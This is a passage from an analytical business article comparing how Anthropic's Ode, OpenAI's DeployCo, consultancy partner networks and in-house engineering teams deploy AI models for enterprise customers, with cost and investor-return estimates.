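Anthropic didn't offer its investors a minimum return, according to Vinn and Hu's sources. If DeployCo's value fell from $14 billion to $6 billion, a $300 million investment in it would still grow to $450 million on the reported terms, even without help from OpenAI. If Ode's value fell by the same 57%, Blackstone's $300 million would shrink to $129 million, assuming it held ordinary shares. Anthropic still attracted Blackstone, which manages more than $1.3 trillion, about four times as much as TPG.

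The cover of Anthropic's filing lists Goldman Sachs, which backs both ventures, first among the underwriters, the banks that sell the new shares. That fits Axios' suggestion that Anthropic wanted the bank's help with going public, though Goldman would have been a likely choice anyway.

### How Ode works

Like DeployCo, Ode bought its first team, acquiring Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm founded in 2024, in May for an undisclosed price. Two of the firm's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, became Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer. Fractional AI had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months and ended that arrangement as part of the deal, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). In August Ode also bought Casper Studios, which strengthened Ode's ability to connect Claude to the systems that customers'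 staff already use, according to Millward's *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (2026).

Ode had about 160 engineers that month. At $250,000 each, they would cost $40 million a year, less than 3% of the $1.5 billion Ode raised. Ode raised a little over $9 million per engineer, and DeployCo raised about $10 million per engineer if it has 400. Both ventures have plenty of money and would struggle to spend it quickly except by buying more companies.

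Ode mainly serves midsized companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) mentions community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, and says consultancies and systems integrators serve the largest businesses. In its example, engineers would work with clinicians at a group of doctors' practices to build tools for documentation and medical coding.

The best public account of Ode's business is Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). AI agents wrote this French summary of The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*, and nobody reviewed it before publication, so some details may be wrong. According to the summary, Ode works with several dozen companies, about half of them from its investors' portfolios, including at least six from Blackstone's.

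Most customers pay Ode a fixed fee and own the software it builds for them, which they can resell without paying a royalty. LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance, paid a few million dollars for an AI agent that cut the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. It now sells the agent to other companies. Its experience suggests that even software companies sometimes need outside engineers.

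DeployCo reportedly plans to share revenue and co-own products, so it would keep earning from an agent like LogicGate's, while Ode gets only its fee. Ode's terms should be easier to sell to a company that worries about helping its competitors, but they may also make it harder for Ode to raise its margins by reusing its work.

Ode would like more customers to pay for results. Fewer than 10% pay performance bonuses, and none of Blackstone's companies do. Blackstone's staff favour such bonuses, though, and usually want to link them to a particular division's EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

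EBITDA matters to an owner who plans to sell the company, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the building-supplies distributor's invoice system adds $792,000 to its profit in a year when higher timber prices add another $500,000. A bonus based on EBITDA would reward Ode for both. Minutes per invoice would be a fairer measure of the engineers' work, but the distributor could process invoices faster without saving any money. Ode settles these terms after signing the contract, once it has collected data on how the business performs.

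Paying for results may be easier when the work is short and the result is simple to count. Hyde, a competitor backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, typically sends two engineers for about four weeks. Nearly half of its contracted revenue depends on results such as car sales targets, Le Fil IA reported. Its chief executive said that demand had roughly doubled each month for three months, but it may have started from a low base.

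### OpenAI's partnerships with consultancies

In February, about three weeks before news of DeployCo, OpenAI signed agreements with McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini, which it calls Frontier Alliances. Denise Dresser told CNBC that OpenAI chose consultancies for their deep relationships with the businesses it wanted to reach, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI signs Frontier Alliances with four major consultancies*. OpenAI wanted much the same from the buyout firms, but consultancies earn fees from their clients for the work, so they have a reason to take part without a promised return.

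The drawback is that consultancies usually work with any company's model. Quinn pointed out in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI* that all four already had agreements with OpenAI's rivals.

In June, OpenAI (2026) added a broader partner network with $150 million of funding and set a target of 300,000 certified consultants by the end of the year. Partners can rise through three tiers by selling more and showing that they can deploy the technology. OpenAI is also testing a programme that teaches some partners' staff the methods of its forward deployed engineers.

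The $150 million also has to cover other support, so it comes to at most $500 per consultant. Anthropic (2026) has committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, or $10,000 each. OpenAI's number is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. An extra $500 of training might teach a consultant what the products do, but probably not how to rebuild a distributor's invoice system.

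The first engineers to join Anthropic's programme include staff from McKinsey, Bain and Capgemini. All three firms own part of DeployCo, but they are evidently still building up expertise in a rival's models.

IBM joined OpenAI's network of sellers in August. IBM (2026) said that the two companies would sell together and that it would put OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use. It would also send "forward-deployed units" of engineers and consultants to work directly with clients, and thousands of its staff would earn expert-level OpenAI certificates. An IBM executive gave TechCrunch a figure of tens of thousands, mostly existing employees (Сизов, 2026, *IBM співпрацює з OpenAI для розвитку корпоративного штучного інтелекту*). The larger number may include people with more basic training. The companies didn't disclose the financial terms. IBM had announced a similar alliance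 with Anthropic less than a year earlier.

### Competition with DeployCo for the same work

IBM plans to redesign work in finance, procurement, customer operations and human resources. That work would include handling the distributor's invoices, so IBM and DeployCo could easily bid for the same job. OpenAI says that DeployCo will work "closely with and alongside" the Frontier Alliance partners, but it hasn't explained publicly who gets a customer that both DeployCo and a partner want.

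OpenAI would make more from any single job if DeployCo won it. OpenAI would collect $48,000 a year for tokens whoever did the work, but DeployCo would also earn a gross profit of $225,000, and OpenAI's 71% share of that is about $160,000. The minimum return for DeployCo's investors gives OpenAI another reason to favour DeployCo, because every good customer OpenAI passes to IBM makes DeployCo less able to pay them.

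But consultancies can take on far more jobs. If IBM did five jobs that DeployCo had no engineers for, OpenAI would receive $240,000 a year for tokens without hiring anyone. That is more than OpenAI would make from one DeployCo job in the first year, and five times what it would make from that job in each later year. As long as engineers are scarce, OpenAI should want both DeployCo and the consultancies, and the two will rarely compete directly.

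The conflict could become serious once the consultancies have enough trained people. A consultancy that suspected OpenAI of sending the best customers to DeployCo could start recommending Claude instead, and most of the large ones already know how to install it. DeployCo's investors have the opposite worry, because OpenAI is teaching DeployCo's competitors the methods that were supposed to distinguish it from them.

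Anthropic has a similar problem. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described Ode as a direct competitor to the large consultancies. But under Anthropic's rough rule, Ode serves midsized companies and the integrators lead the work for the largest. OpenAI would find this rule harder to copy because DeployCo also works for large companies and needs big contracts to justify its valuation.

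### Microsoft, Google and in-house engineers

AI companies can also employ the engineers themselves. Microsoft has long had consultants and engineers who help large customers install its products, and its FastTrack service offers deployment help at no extra charge to customers with enough licences. By July, 赵 had written in a headline that OpenAI was following Microsoft in setting up an "FDE company", where FDE stands for forward deployed engineer. Google's cloud business also has a consulting arm and has recruited forward deployed engineers for generative AI projects.

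Microsoft and Google can recover the cost of engineers who help customers more easily than DeployCo can, because they have more to sell. Suppose an engineer's help leads a company to pay $30 a month for each of 5,000 employees. That brings in $1.8 million a year, enough to employ seven engineers at $250,000 each. The same customer may also buy more storage and computing. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, so its engineers can compete with DeployCo using the same technology.

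OpenAI and Anthropic keep their own teams alongside their ventures. According to Le Fil IA, Anthropic's engineers try to retain the software they build and license it to the customer, and some companies have refused those terms. A separate company like Ode can therefore offer different terms and win customers that Anthropic's own team can't.

### What each method costs

| | DeployCo | Ode | OpenAI's consultancy partners | In-house teams |
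|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | More than $4 billion | $1.5 billion, according to press reports | $150 million from OpenAI for the partner network | The AI company's own budget |
| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic claims no control; it reportedly provided a fifth of the money | Each consultancy controls its own work | The AI company |
| Promise to investors | Reported minimum of 17.5% a year, with a cap | No minimum return, according to Reuters' sources | No outside investors | No outside investors |
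| Who does the work | Hundreds of engineers, some on loan from OpenAI | About 160 engineers in August, with help from Anthropic's staff | The consultancies' staff | Employees |
| Which customers come first | Companies with a long relationship with OpenAI, and at least one owned by its investors | Midsized companies, about half of them linked to investors | The consultancies' existing clients | Usually large customers |

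Unless DeployCo does very well, the guaranteed return is the most expensive way to pay for distribution. It could cost OpenAI roughly $2.5 billion more than a loan at 10% interest, enough to pay 2,000 engineers for five years or fund the partner network almost 17 times over. OpenAI probably couldn't have found 2,000 suitable engineers, but it could have spent much more on training its partners' staff.

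There is little evidence so far that the guarantee brought in more customers than ordinary equity would have. Ode reportedly has several dozen customers, while only one new DeployCo customer is publicly known. This comparison is weak because DeployCo may well have customers it hasn't named. Ode's main investors also have a stronger incentive to make introductions, because Ode is smaller and each of them owns a larger share of it. If Blackstone owns a fifth of Ode, a $225,000 gross profit on one job is worth $45,000 to it. The same profit at DeployCo would be worth $8,000 to an investor that put in $500 million. Blackstone's larger share also gives it a larger conflict of interest when it recommends Ode to companies it owns.

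Anthropic gave up most of the potential gains in return. If Ode were someday worth $50 billion, a fifth of it would be worth $10 billion, while OpenAI would keep at least $35.7 billion of a DeployCo worth the same. OpenAI's deal makes sense if it expects deployment to become a huge business in its own right. If OpenAI mainly wanted more companies to use its models, Anthropic seems to have found a cheaper way to do that, since it collects the token revenue from Ode's customers regardless of how much of Ode it owns.

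Subsidizing partners costs an AI company the least per person but earns the least loyalty, because IBM and the big consultancies will install whichever model a client prefers. In-house engineers are loyal and can tell the product teams directly what customers need, but the AI company has to find and pay them all. It probably makes sense to use in-house engineers for the hardest problems and partners for common ones. A joint venture makes the most sense for serving midsized companies, which often lack engineers and may be too small to interest the largest consultancies. Ode was set up for those companies, and DeployCo's investors own many of them.
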